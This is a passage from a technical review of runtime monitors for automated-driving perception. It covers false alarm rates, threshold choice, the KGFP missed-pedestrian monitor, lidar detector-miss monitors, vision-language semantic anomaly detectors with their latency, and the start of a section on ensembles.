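*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of the network's correct outputs. The monitor then raises false alarms on the other 5%, a rate far too high for a car.

A camera that takes 10 frames per second produces 36,000 frames an hour. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the monitor flags about 1,800 harmless frames an hour, or one every two seconds. Suppose that one frame in 100,000 is hazardous and the monitor catches 95% of those. It then raises 0.34 justified alarms an hour. The probability that a given alarm is real is

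(0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00019,

or about one in 5,000. If the car braked at every alarm, it would be undrivable. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 frames, with the monitor still catching 95% of the hazardous ones.

AUROC does not show this problem for either frames or pixels, but engineers can at least multiply FPR95 by the number of frames per hour to estimate false alarms per hour.

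### Successive frames

A car can ignore isolated alarms and react only when several frames in a row trigger one. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, requiring five in a row would reduce them from 1,800 an hour to about one every 90 hours. The rule would delay the car's reaction by half a second.

However, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A wet road or a low sun can trigger the monitor for minutes. If all 1,800 flagged frames came from one three-minute stretch of wet road, the rule would remove almost none of them. One long false alarm is easier to handle than many short ones, but it would still disable the function for those three minutes.

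The perception network's errors can also be correlated, as with the stop sign behind a branch. In Salvi and colleagues' scenario, software that tracks objects over time loses a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. With a miss rate of 10% per frame, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁴ if the misses are independent, but 10% if they all come from the one in ten stopped cars that the network never recognises.

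This also changes how to interpret the 36,000-frame example. If hazardous frames come in runs of 14, a rate of one hazardous frame in 100,000 means one dangerous event about every 39 hours. A monitor may be good enough if it reacts in time to any frame in the run, but if it misses the first frame because of a lasting condition such as darkness, it may miss the whole run. Developers can measure this only on continuous video. Henriksson left time series out of his thesis because he had no access to suitable public datasets.

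### Choosing a threshold for unknown failures

The threshold also has to work for failures that nobody has foreseen. Dang and colleagues tested how well developers can choose it, again on small images. They combined three familiar datasets, two networks and four monitoring methods, which gave 24 monitors, and exposed each to nine threats of the same kinds as in the perfect-detector experiment. They chose the threshold from four different sets of images:

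1. familiar images only
2. familiar images and examples of the threat that the monitor would face in the test
3. familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
4. familiar images and examples of all nine threats

The second set gave the best thresholds. But developers who already have examples of the threat would normally add them to the network's training data, and a monitor is mainly there for threats they do not know. Without examples of the coming threat, adding the other eight threats did not make up for the gap, and using familiar images alone was the best choice overall.

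Dang and colleagues explain that a broad mixture of threats makes the monitor's scores overlap more. The network still classifies some images correctly even though they look very different from the training data, while an attack can cause an error with barely visible changes. A threshold chosen for the whole mixture may not suit any of the individual threats.

The measure used for choosing the threshold also matters. At first, the team used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are justified) and recall (the share of errors caught):

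F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting threshold rejected every test image. If 90% of the images used for tuning are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95. The team got better results from familiar images with the g-mean:

g-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

This is zero if the monitor rejects everything.

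Even the g-mean can be highest at the wrong threshold for a car. A monitor that catches 95% of errors with a false alarm rate of 5% scores 0.95. One that catches 80% with a false alarm rate of 0.01% scores only 0.89, although it raises about four false alarms an hour instead of 1,800. A carmaker would have to set the threshold by how many false alarms the driving function can tolerate, then measure how many errors the monitor still catches.

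### Reasons to keep OOD detection

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises two objections to OOD detectors as a safeguard. First, a car on a motorway cannot pause its perception while the images are unfamiliar. Second, a detector will reduce errors by some margin, but safety-critical uses need a precise estimate of the errors that remain, and tests on image collections do not provide one. Both objections also apply to model-error monitors.

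An OOD alarm can still be useful when the network's output is correct. A safety case relies on tests in certain conditions, and the alarm can warn that the car has left those conditions. Hodge and colleagues point out that developers cannot assume safety guarantees still hold once a system has left its ODD, and that in complex environments the system needs monitoring to detect when this happens. If the car enters a type of street that is missing from the test data, the network may perform well, but nobody has evidence that it will. Driving more slowly is then reasonable, whether or not the next output is wrong.

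For this purpose, the monitor can judge a set of images instead of every frame. Guérin and colleagues suggest calling a set OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. They note that this definition could help to detect a drop in performance over time from the share of OOD inputs in consecutive data. A car could, for instance, respond when that share rises over several minutes. This would be too slow for a pedestrian who steps into the road, but fast enough for a change of weather or region.

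OOD alarms can also help after the drive. Hodge and colleagues want systems to log any evidence during operation that would invalidate the safety case, and developers to plan how they will respond to alerts. A false alarm that only saves an image for later inspection uses some storage and working time but does not make the car brake.

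## Predicting missed pedestrians: the KGFP monitor

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box for that person, so a monitor has no box uncertainty to estimate, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*. An OOD detector may not help either, because networks also miss people in ordinary scenes.

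The confidence of the other boxes can even be misleading. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a simple monitor that flags a lidar scan if the highest confidence score in it is low. Its AUROC for recognising scans with a missed object was 0.44, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because scans with missed objects contain more objects, so at least one is more likely to get a high score.

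A monitor therefore has to find signs of the miss somewhere else, such as in the network's internal values. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced how two common detectors lose objects. Both detectors start with many candidate boxes, adjust their positions, classify their contents and remove duplicates. An object can get lost in five ways:

- No candidate box covers it.
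- The adjustment moves the box off it.
- The classifier gives it the wrong class.
- The classifier treats it as background.
- The removal of duplicates keeps a badly placed box and discards the correct one.

In every case but the first, the detector had a box on the object at some stage, so its internal values may contain a trace of the object. But Miller and colleagues also found that the reasons for misses on benchmark photographs do not reliably indicate the reasons for misses in robotics data, which include poor lighting and motion blur. A monitor trained on misses in one setting may therefore not recognise them in another.

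### Comparing the detector with a second vision model

Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP) is a monitor trained specifically on people the detector missed. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch developed it at two Fraunhofer institutes in Germany and describe it in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026). It monitors YOLOv8, a successor to the detector in SMIRK, using DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabeled images.

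The team first ran YOLOv8 on photographs from COCO in which people had already marked every person. They labelled an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person, meaning that no box overlapped the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. All other images counted as safe. KGFP then learned to predict this label in four steps:

1. YOLOv8 processes the image, and KGFP takes its internal features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
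2. DINO summarises the whole image in 768 numbers.
3. KGFP combines the three scales and relates them to DINO's summary.
4. Two small networks, called encoders, convert the combined features and DINO's summary into vectors of 64 numbers each, e_d and e_w.

The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

s = (e_d · e_w) / (‖e_d‖ ‖e_w‖)

During training, the encoders learn to make the vectors point in similar directions for safe images and different directions for unsafe ones. KGFP accepts an image if s is above 0.843, which means the angle between the vectors is less than about 32 degrees.

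Two random vectors of 64 numbers are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine near zero. Zimmermann and colleagues see this as a built-in safeguard, since meaningless input would trigger an alarm by default. However, the features of an unfamiliar image are not random, so such an image might not trigger one.

### Results on photographs and artwork

The main measure is person recall, the share of people whom YOLOv8 detects, counted only in the images that the monitor accepts. The baselines for KGFP are three standard OOD scores calculated from YOLOv8's features. KNN is a nearest-neighbour detector, ViM measures how far the features depart from their main patterns of variation in the training data, and GRAM checks whether correlations between features stay within the range seen in training.

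The team set each threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on COCO images and used the same threshold on COCO-O, a collection of images with a different visual style. The table gives person recall in percent.

| Test images | No monitor | Best of the three OOD scores | KGFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 64.3 | 65.5 (ViM) | 84.5 |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1 | 68.3 (KNN) | 71.4 |
| Crafts and toys | 31.5 | 38.5 (KNN) | 37.0 |
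| Paintings | 29.7 | 32.8 (KNN) | 36.2 |
| Sketches | 24.9 | 34.1 (ViM) | 29.5 |
| Cartoons | 13.2 | 14.9 (ViM) | 19.3 |
| Tattoos | 9.5 | 11.2 (ViM) | 11.9 |
| Average of the six styles | 29.1 | 32.8 (KNN) | 34.2 |

On ordinary COCO images, the OOD scores achieved 65.1% to 65.5%, hardly better than using no monitor. Their AUROC for separating safe from unsafe images was 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.93 for KGFP. Most of the misses in these images evidently had little to do with novelty.

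When the visual style changed, KGFP's average lead over KNN shrank to 1.4 percentage points, and OOD scores did better than KGFP on sketches and on crafts and toys. In the cartoons that KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 still missed about four out of five people. Zimmermann and colleagues write in their conclusion that recall is 85% on both familiar images and new visual domains, but in their results it is 34.2% on new domains. In rain, snow and fog, which matter most for driving, YOLOv8 missed 29% of the people in accepted images, compared with 34% without a monitor.

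The comparison with the OOD scores is also uneven, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because only KGFP was trained on examples of failures. A classifier trained with the same labels on DINO's features alone reached 69.1% on COCO. One trained on both DINO's and YOLOv8's features reached 83.7%, so using the angle as the score added only 0.8 points. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained with labels on YOLOv8's features alone, which would show how much DINO contributes.

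### What an increase to 84.5% means

Recall rises on the remaining images because KGFP sets aside those in which YOLOv8 does badly. YOLOv8 detects no more pedestrians than it did without the monitor, so its recall over all images is still 64.3%.

A false positive here is a safe image that KGFP rejects, so the 5% limit applies only to safe images. Zimmermann and colleagues do not report what share of all images KGFP rejects. If half of the images were unsafe, and KGFP rejected two-thirds of those and 5% of the safe ones, it would reject 36% of all images.

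The published figures do set a lower limit on how many people are in the rejected images. If r is their share of all people, and d is the share of them whom YOLOv8 detected, then

0.643 = 0.845 × (1 − r) + d × r, so r = 0.202 / (0.845 − d).

Even if YOLOv8 found nobody in the rejected images (d = 0), those images would contain 24% of all people. If it found half of them, the figure would be 59%. A car can't drive normally in all these situations, so availability could fall considerably.

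The same calculation shows that KGFP is useful, because the images it rejected must contain at least two-thirds of the people YOLOv8 missed. Up to a third may still be in images that KGFP accepted as safe.

Some of the gain may come from rejecting crowded images. The test images contain four people on average, and missing one spectator in the background is enough to label a whole image unsafe. A rule that rejected every image with many people would probably also raise recall, but the team did not include such a rule in its comparison. The team says the all-or-nothing label may be too coarse and suggests predicting the number or location of missed people instead.

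The detector's settings also affect the result. YOLOv8 discarded every box with a confidence below 0.5, so some of the missed people may have had a box with a lower score. Lowering the threshold would recover them but also produce more false detections. A carmaker would need to know whether KGFP is better than this much simpler change.

### What a driving test would need

COCO consists of everyday photographs, and all 2,693 test images contain people. The test therefore cannot measure how often KGFP would raise an alarm on an empty road. A false alarm rate of 5% would also be far too high for a car.

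A driving test would need continuous video from the car's own camera, including long stretches without pedestrians. It should have separate counts for people the car might hit and people on a distant pavement. It should also account for tracking software, which can bridge a few missed frames, as in Salvi and colleagues' scenario. Developers should set the alarm threshold on images that were not used to train the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues set theirs on part of the COCO data used to train YOLOv8, so the false positive rate on new images may not be 5%.

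Guerin and colleagues show how to evaluate a monitor by its effect on the car. In the driving simulator CARLA, they equipped a car with emergency braking for pedestrians and a monitor that stopped the car whenever it detected an anomaly, such as low contrast in the image. The simulator can repeat an episode from the same starting conditions, so they could compare runs with and without the monitor to measure how well it prevented accidents and how much driving time the car lost.

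KGFP has to run DINO on top of YOLOv8, which Zimmermann and colleagues say adds significant computing time, though they leave measuring it to future work. They suggest checking only every few frames, but if YOLOv8 missed a pedestrian who stepped out between two checks, KGFP could not flag the miss until the next one.

### Finding the missed object

KGFP gives one score for the whole image, so it does not show where the missed person is. Some earlier monitors were designed to locate the missed object. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained a second network on the internal features of a traffic sign detector to find signs it had discarded. With the alarm set to catch 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of the alarms were correct on both Belgian and German data.

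Yang and colleagues trained a network to draw boxes around cars that another detector had missed. On KITTI, it found 88% of these cars, and 82% of its boxes were correct. However, they used only images with at least one missed car, so these figures do not include false alarms on images where the original detector had found every car. The original detector was also fairly easy to improve on, since it had not been trained on driving images.

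Such a monitor is effectively a second detector, and Yang and colleagues added its boxes to the first detector's output. A second detector helps only if it misses different objects. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three types of detector on COCO images. The main detector missed a person in 27% to 34% of the images. A second person detector of the same type exposed a miss in only 3% to 20% of the images with misses. Detecting body parts worked better. The system raises an alarm if it finds a head or an arm that belongs to no detected person. This exposed misses in 40% to 52% of those images, and 77% to 85% of the alarms were correct. The test left out people smaller than about 2,250 pixels, so it provides little evidence about distant pedestrians.

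### Misses in the path of the car

Most research on driving data addresses only whether the detector has missed something in the current frame. The answer depends heavily on which objects a study counts. The table compares three studies of the same lidar detector, CenterPoint, on the nuScenes dataset.

| Area in which a miss counts | Frames with a miss | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere around the car | 98% | 0.93 |
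| An ellipse around the car, 50 m long and 20 m wide | 75% | 0.81 |
| A corridor ahead, 50 m long and 11 m wide | 15% | 0.70 |

The first AUROC comes from *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that features from a middle layer of the detector gave better warnings than those from the last layer (AUROC 0.93 versus 0.89). On KITTI, the input to the first layer was best (0.84 versus 0.80 for the last layer). Lidar data are sparse, and early layers preserve more spatial detail.

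But an alarm in 98% of frames is useless, even if every alarm is correct. In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) therefore counted only objects near the car. On KITTI, this reduced the share of frames counted as having a miss from 63% to 33%.

*TRIM* narrows the area further, to the road ahead. Its monitor summarises the detector's internal values with simple statistics, such as their mean and maximum, and follows them over four frames. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.70. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor had to flag 76% of the harmless frames. Even when set to catch only half of the frames with a miss, it flagged 24% of the harmless ones, so only about one alarm in four was real. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe it as a lightweight additional signal,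 not a standalone safety mechanism.

The area explains only part of the decline from 0.93 to 0.70. The studies also used different monitors, and *TRIM* counts an object as detected if a box of the right class lies within three metres, which is more lenient than the rule in the other two. Still, the monitor with the best AUROC was tested on the task that matters least for driving.

Results for cameras also vary. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combined features from several layers of two detectors and achieved an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.91 on KITTI, but only 0.72 to 0.80 on the more varied BDD100K. In one BDD100K test, the monitor flagged all but 3% of the frames with a miss. Since its AUROC there was 0.72, it must also have flagged roughly half or more of the frames without a miss, assuming its ROC curve has the usual shape.

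### The need for labelled failures

KGFP and the feature-based driving monitors learn from images with labelled objects, some of which the detector has missed. These examples become scarcer as the detector improves. Keser and Knoll attribute weaker results at one alarm threshold on KITTI to this scarcity, because their more accurate detector left few frames with errors.

The labels are also specific to the detector. Yang and colleagues found that two detectors missed different objects in the same images, so a carmaker that updates its network has to produce new failure labels for the monitor. Keser and Knoll took their labels from images held back from the detector's training, which show its errors more realistically than the COCO training data used for KGFP. But the human annotations were incomplete, and some apparent false alarms came from frames in which the detector had found a real vehicle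 or bicycle that nobody had marked.

Developers can find some failures without new labels. *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes a search through ordinary driving video for objects that a detector finds in one frame but not in the next, or in only one of two stereo cameras. Yang and colleagues observe that this search cannot reveal an object that the detector misses in both images. In *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024) use the apparent motion between successive images to help developers identify dangerous errors in pedestrian detection.

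Such searches can supply more training examples, but only of failures that have already occurred. If developers also retrain the detector on these examples, the monitor has to learn from the errors that remain.

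## Vision-language models as anomaly detectors in driving

KGFP and similar monitors look for objects that a detector has missed. A car can also misread a scene in which it has recognised every object. In one case, a Tesla met a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, and its display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. In other cases, cars braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such cases semantic anomalies.

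Each object in these scenes is familiar and only the combination is unusual, so an OOD detector is unlikely to flag them. Recognising the problem takes general knowledge, such as knowing that traffic lights on a truck are cargo. Large language models learn much of this knowledge from enormous amounts of text. Vision-language models (VLMs) have it too, and they also accept images.

### A language model with a list of objects

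Elhafsi and colleagues recreated such scenes in the CARLA simulator. They staged 16 drives past a picture of a stop sign, 18 with a traffic light on a truck, 15 with a strange object such as an elephant in the next lane, and 20 ordinary drives. The semantic anomalies made the simulated car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection. The monitor examined two images a second:

1. An object detector, OWL-ViT, produced a list of short descriptions, such as "a car on the road".
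2. A program inserted the list into a prompt that contained a worked example.
3. OpenAI's language model text-davinci-003 considered whether each object was common and whether it could make the car do something unsafe. It then classified the scene as normal or anomalous.

The monitor caught 92% of the 50 anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of the images without anomalies. In ordinary drives with traffic lights, the false alarm rate was 46%. Most of the errors came from OWL-ViT, the object detector. With correct object lists, the monitor caught all 50 anomalies and the false alarm rate fell to 8%.

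The 92% detection rate is easier to reach than it sounds, because a single alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a detection. In the drives with anomalies, the monitor's false alarm rate was 12%. If an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, or ten images, random alarms at that rate would detect it 72% of the time.

Two conventional detectors caught far fewer anomalies than the language model. The Mahalanobis distance caught 48%, and SCOD, which estimates epistemic uncertainty, caught 30%. But the team had set both detectors' thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate in ordinary drives, where the language model's rate was about 32%.

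The ranking was reversed for mistakes by the car's object detector. The language model flagged 9% of these mistakes and 42% of the correct outputs, while SCOD flagged 80% of the mistakes and 46% of the correct outputs. The language model never received the image, so it had little chance of detecting such mistakes. Its answers were also fragile, as reordering the objects in the prompt reversed its classification of the same scene in two examples.

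### AESOP: a fast check, a slow answer and several fallbacks

A large language model takes seconds to give a careful answer, and the vehicle has to act in the meantime. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system designed to deal with this delay.

AESOP's fast check converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a vector that represents the description's meaning. Like a nearest-neighbour detector, it uses cosine similarity to compare this vector with stored embeddings of earlier scenes that the vehicle handled well. The anomaly score is high if no earlier scene resembles the present one. In most tests, Sinha and colleagues based the score on the five most similar scenes instead of only the closest. They set the threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes would pass when each was compared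 with the others.

An alarm triggers a query to a larger language model, which determines whether the anomaly matters and, if so, which fallback to use. The planner has already calculated a path to each fallback, such as an alternative landing site, and made these paths identical for the first K seconds, where K is the longest time the answer should take. The vehicle follows this shared section while it waits, usually slowing down, so that every fallback is still within reach when the answer arrives. If the anomaly is harmless, the vehicle resumes its task.

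Sinha and colleagues proved that the vehicle reaches the chosen fallback within a fixed time if the answer arrives within time K. They tested the complete system on a drone. In 500 simulated flights with K set to 1.5 seconds, AESOP reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that kept fallbacks open but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of the flights, and one that planned a fallback only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%.

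The 100% success rate includes every case where the system reached the fallback chosen by the language model, even if the choice was bad. In a text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and intervened needlessly for 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and intervened needlessly for 28%. But GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to answer a query from the drone, compared with 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5, so the team used GPT-3.5 on the real drone.

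For the real drone, they set K to 4.3 seconds, long enough for 95% of 500 trial queries. About one query in twenty would therefore take too long and break the condition of the proof. No query did so in their test flights, and they leave to future work what the drone should do when an answer is late. A car would need a rule for this case, such as stopping.

The delay also matters more in a car. The real drone flew at no more than 1 metre per second, so it moved at most 4.3 metres during a 4.3-second wait. At 100 km/h, a car covers 119 metres in that time unless it slows down. If the fast check runs ten times a second and flags 5% of ordinary scenes at random, a false alarm comes about two seconds after each answer, and the car then waits three seconds for the next answer. It would drive cautiously unnecessarily about 60% of the time.

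### FORTRESS: finding fallbacks in the surroundings

AESOP chooses among fallbacks that engineers have defined in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, for which engineers supply only general descriptions, such as "vacant road shoulders". During normal operation, the VLM Molmo marks matching places in the camera image, and a language model lists about ten kinds of danger, such as "near human". When a separate monitor raises an alarm, FORTRESS plans a path to one of the stored places, avoiding anything whose description is unusually close to one of the dangers.

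Most of the slow work is finished before the alarm. On a drone, Molmo took 5.8 seconds, and listing the dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the language model. After an alarm, the danger check took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.3 seconds.

For cars, Ganai and colleagues tested only the danger check and used synthetic text. With the best embedding model in their main comparison, the check correctly identified 83% of the unsafe descriptions and 98% of the safe ones. The same model did poorly on data from a walking robot, where the check correctly identified only 51% and 82%, compared with 82% and 98% using another embedding model.

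Stored fallbacks can also go out of date. At 50 km/h, a car travels 81 metres in the time Molmo takes to process one image, and by then another vehicle may have stopped on the shoulder. Molmo also sometimes picked places close to people or cars. Ganai and colleagues leave moving targets, such as a gap in the next lane, to future work.

### Matching images with names

OWL-ViT is an open-vocabulary detector, meaning it looks for whatever objects a developer names. It works on the same principle as CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the internet. One network converts images into vectors and the other converts text, and an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors.

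A developer can look for anomalies by listing the names of expected and unexpected things and calculating how well an image matches each. Suppose a picture of a horse-drawn carriage has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "horse-drawn carriage", 0.27 with "truck" and 0.26 with "cyclist". CLIP multiplies these values by about 100 before applying softmax, which gives "horse-drawn carriage" a probability of 94%. If the list omits "horse-drawn carriage", "truck" gets 73%.

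The method therefore depends on someone naming the anomaly, or something like it, in advance. Naming anomalies can also cause errors. In the 2023 experiment, OWL-ViT mislabeled a real stop sign as an "image of a stop sign on a billboard".

Small objects are another weakness. Common versions of CLIP shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a box 6 pixels wide in an image 2,048 pixels wide would become less than one pixel wide. The car can analyse parts of the image separately, but this takes more computing time. Unusual viewpoints are probably difficult too, since the internet photographs used to train CLIP seldom show views like the underside of an overturned truck.

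CLIP can also work without names, by comparing the camera image with stored images from earlier drives. On the CARLA scenes, Sinha and colleagues tested this version of AESOP's fast check and versions that use text embeddings from the language models Mistral and MPNet. For the rows marked "new routes", the stored data excluded all routes on which anomalies occurred.

| Detector | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
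|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |
| MPNet, correct object lists | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral, correct object lists | 95% | 5% |
| Mistral, new routes | 96% | 19% |
| CLIP | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, new routes | 99% | 57% |

On new routes, CLIP flagged harmless scenery because its vectors represent appearance as well as meaning. Mistral performed better, but it was using object lists that the team had corrected by hand. With OWL-ViT's uncorrected lists, accuracy was 70% at best. Mistral took 0.32 seconds per scene on the drone's computer, while MPNet took 0.03 seconds but missed almost a third of the anomalies.

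### Newer models on larger tests

Researchers have since tested newer, much improved VLMs on more varied scenes. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop et al., 2025) compared 33 models on real driving images. The share of anomalies caught rose by about 18.5 percentage points when a model first described the road, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the environment separately.

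The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, on images labelled with this method. It caught 90.8% of the anomalies, and its overall accuracy was 93.8%. If half of the test images were normal, its false alarm rate was about 3%, or about two a minute at one image per second. A VLM also drafted the test labels, which two people then corrected. Any anomaly that both the VLM and the reviewers missed would count as normal.

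Results on video are weaker. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1 on clips for the hazard perception test that British learner drivers take. The model detected 77% of the hazards but also flagged 47% of the normal scenes.

Developers can store a vision-language model's weights with fewer bits to fit it into a car. A 4-bit format called NF4 gave the best results on still images of road damage. On video, the NF4 version detected 10.6% of the hazards and flagged 10% of the normal scenes, which is no better than chance. Its accuracy was still higher than the uncompressed version's (69% compared with 60%) because most scenes were normal and it raised few alarms, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

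Runwal and colleagues set targets of at least 80% precision, which they assign to ASIL B, and at least 90% recall (the share of hazards caught), which they assign to ASIL D. These targets do not come from ISO 26262. The monitor reached 82.8% precision on still images, and they conclude that it meets the precision target. But 79% of those images showed damage, so an alarm on every image would have reached 79% precision. On video, precision was 38%. They advise against using the monitor as the only safety layer until it meets the recall target.

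In November 2026, several members of the same team published *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026), which describes a monitor that checks the car's behaviour instead of the scene. The VLM Qwen3.8-27B receives up to 2.5 seconds of video, ending before the decisive moment, and predicts whether the car should continue, slow down, stop or wait. A second step compares this prediction with what the car did. On 235 computer-generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of the wrong actions with 12% false alarms. A simpler version that classified the whole video in one step caught 54% with 7% false alarms.

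The monitor has a serious weakness in detecting ignored hazards, which the average does not show. In a variant with hand-marked decision times, it caught only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road, compared with 65 of 70 in which the car reacted to something harmless.

The prompt also told the model to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them. Adejumo and colleagues chose this instruction from more than 30 wordings by testing them on the same 235 clips. It raised the accuracy of the one-step version from 62% to 75%, but it may not help with anomalies that nobody thought to mention. After further training, the model's accuracy was 94% when the training and test clips came from the same scenarios and about 73% when they came from different ones.

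Some dangers depend on how people relate to each other. In *SENSE-VAD*, Nguyen, Bekit and Yilmaz (2026) simulated scenes such as a child running away from a parent, and found that 11 video anomaly detectors did worse on these than on unusual movements. The work was partly motivated by Waymo's recall of nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026, after cars had failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and had driven into motorway construction zones.

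### Answers without visual evidence

A VLM can also describe things that are not there, or answer without using the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open models on driving questions. The models often relied on typical language patterns, reacted little to changes in the scene, and gave confident answers even without an image. A plausible explanation from a VLM monitor therefore does not prove that it used the camera image.

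*VLADriveBench* (2026) measured hallucinations in driving systems built on VLMs. With a pedestrian in the lane, the hallucination rate was 50% to 72% for ORION, depending on the distance, and 17% to 19% for Alpamayo 1.5. With a stopped car blocking the lane, Alpamayo 1.5 had no hallucinations.

Before installing a model, developers can measure how often it invents objects. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) divides the number of invented objects by the number of different objects that are in the image, on the model's list, or both. If a model names six of eight real objects and invents two more, the ratio is 2/10. An invented tree counts as much as an invented pedestrian, so a carmaker would also have to consider what each error would make the car do.

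### Response times

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that checking a danger can take so long that the car crashes. In *LSRE* (2025), a large VLM in the cloud took a median of 2.9 seconds to assess a scene, and 5% of the answers took more than 3.7 seconds. The table compares these times with those of the other monitors. The times for AESOP are means, and the time for Adejumo and colleagues is the median for the variant with hand-marked decision times.

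| Monitor | Hardware | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP, fast check with MPNet | Drone computer | 0.05 s | 0.7 m |
| Runwal and colleagues | Desktop graphics card | 0.49 s | 7 m |
| Large VLM in *LSRE* | Cloud | 2.9 s | 41 m |
| AESOP, slow check with GPT-3.5 | Cloud | 3.1 s | 43 m |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Data-centre processor | 47 s | 651 m |

Runwal and colleagues argue that half a second of calculation time is acceptable because semantic anomalies develop over seconds. This is true of a closed ramp that is visible from far away, but not of a child who runs into the road. In their video test, a new assessment also began only every two seconds, so up to 2.5 seconds could pass before the system assessed a new hazard. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in that time. They also recommend requiring several alarms in a row, which would add to the delay.

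Delay is still a problem for the strongest general-purpose models. In September 2026, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four of them steer a real Toyota Corolla slowly around cones in a car park. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway.

### Independence and proof

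The best argument for using a VLM as a monitor is that it makes different mistakes from the perception network. The 2023 experiment supports this, since the language model caught anomalies that SCOD missed, and SCOD caught detector errors that the language model missed. However, this advantage may disappear if the driving system is also built on a VLM. Cosmos-Reason1 was developed from Qwen2.5-VL, the model that Brusnicki and colleagues trained as a monitor. If a carmaker used one of them to drive and the other to monitor, both might classify the same mural as a real road. The monitor would then predict the same wrong action that the car took and raise no alarm. No published experiment appears to have measured how often a monitor and a driving system derived from the same model fail together.

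It is also difficult to prove how well a VLM works. Hodge and colleagues describe a process in which developers keep the verification data out of training. A carmaker cannot show that this was done if the model's supplier does not disclose the training data. The truck with traffic lights has been a well-known example for years, so a new model may recognise it from the internet yet be unable to interpret an equally strange, unpublished scene.

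The provider can also change or withdraw the model. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody can repeat the 2023 experiment with the same model. A carmaker would need a fixed copy, and the NF4 result shows that it would have to test, on video, the exact compressed version that runs in the car.

*LSRE* avoids some of these problems by using the large VLM only during development, to train a much smaller monitor that runs in the car. In normal driving, the small monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.98%, or 8.29% without its filter. If these are shares of frames, 0.98% would still be about 350 flagged frames an hour at ten frames per second. The carmaker can freeze and test the small monitor like any other network, and there is no delay from querying the cloud. But the small monitor may learn the large model's mistakes and may not recognise kinds of scene that were missing from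 its training data.

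## Ensembles and calibrated confidence under changed driving conditions

An ensemble consists of near-copies of the perception network, whereas a vision-language monitor has a different design from the network it checks. Developers train the same design several times from different random starting weights, run every member on each image and measure how much the outputs differ. The members usually agree on images that resemble many training examples. When an image resembles few of them, the starting weights have more influence, so the outputs are more likely to diverge.

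Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. It normally stops once training is over, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it running in operation, so 32 passes over the same image produce 32 slightly different outputs. In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues describe it as a form of ensemble whose members share their weights.

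### Disagreement and shared doubt

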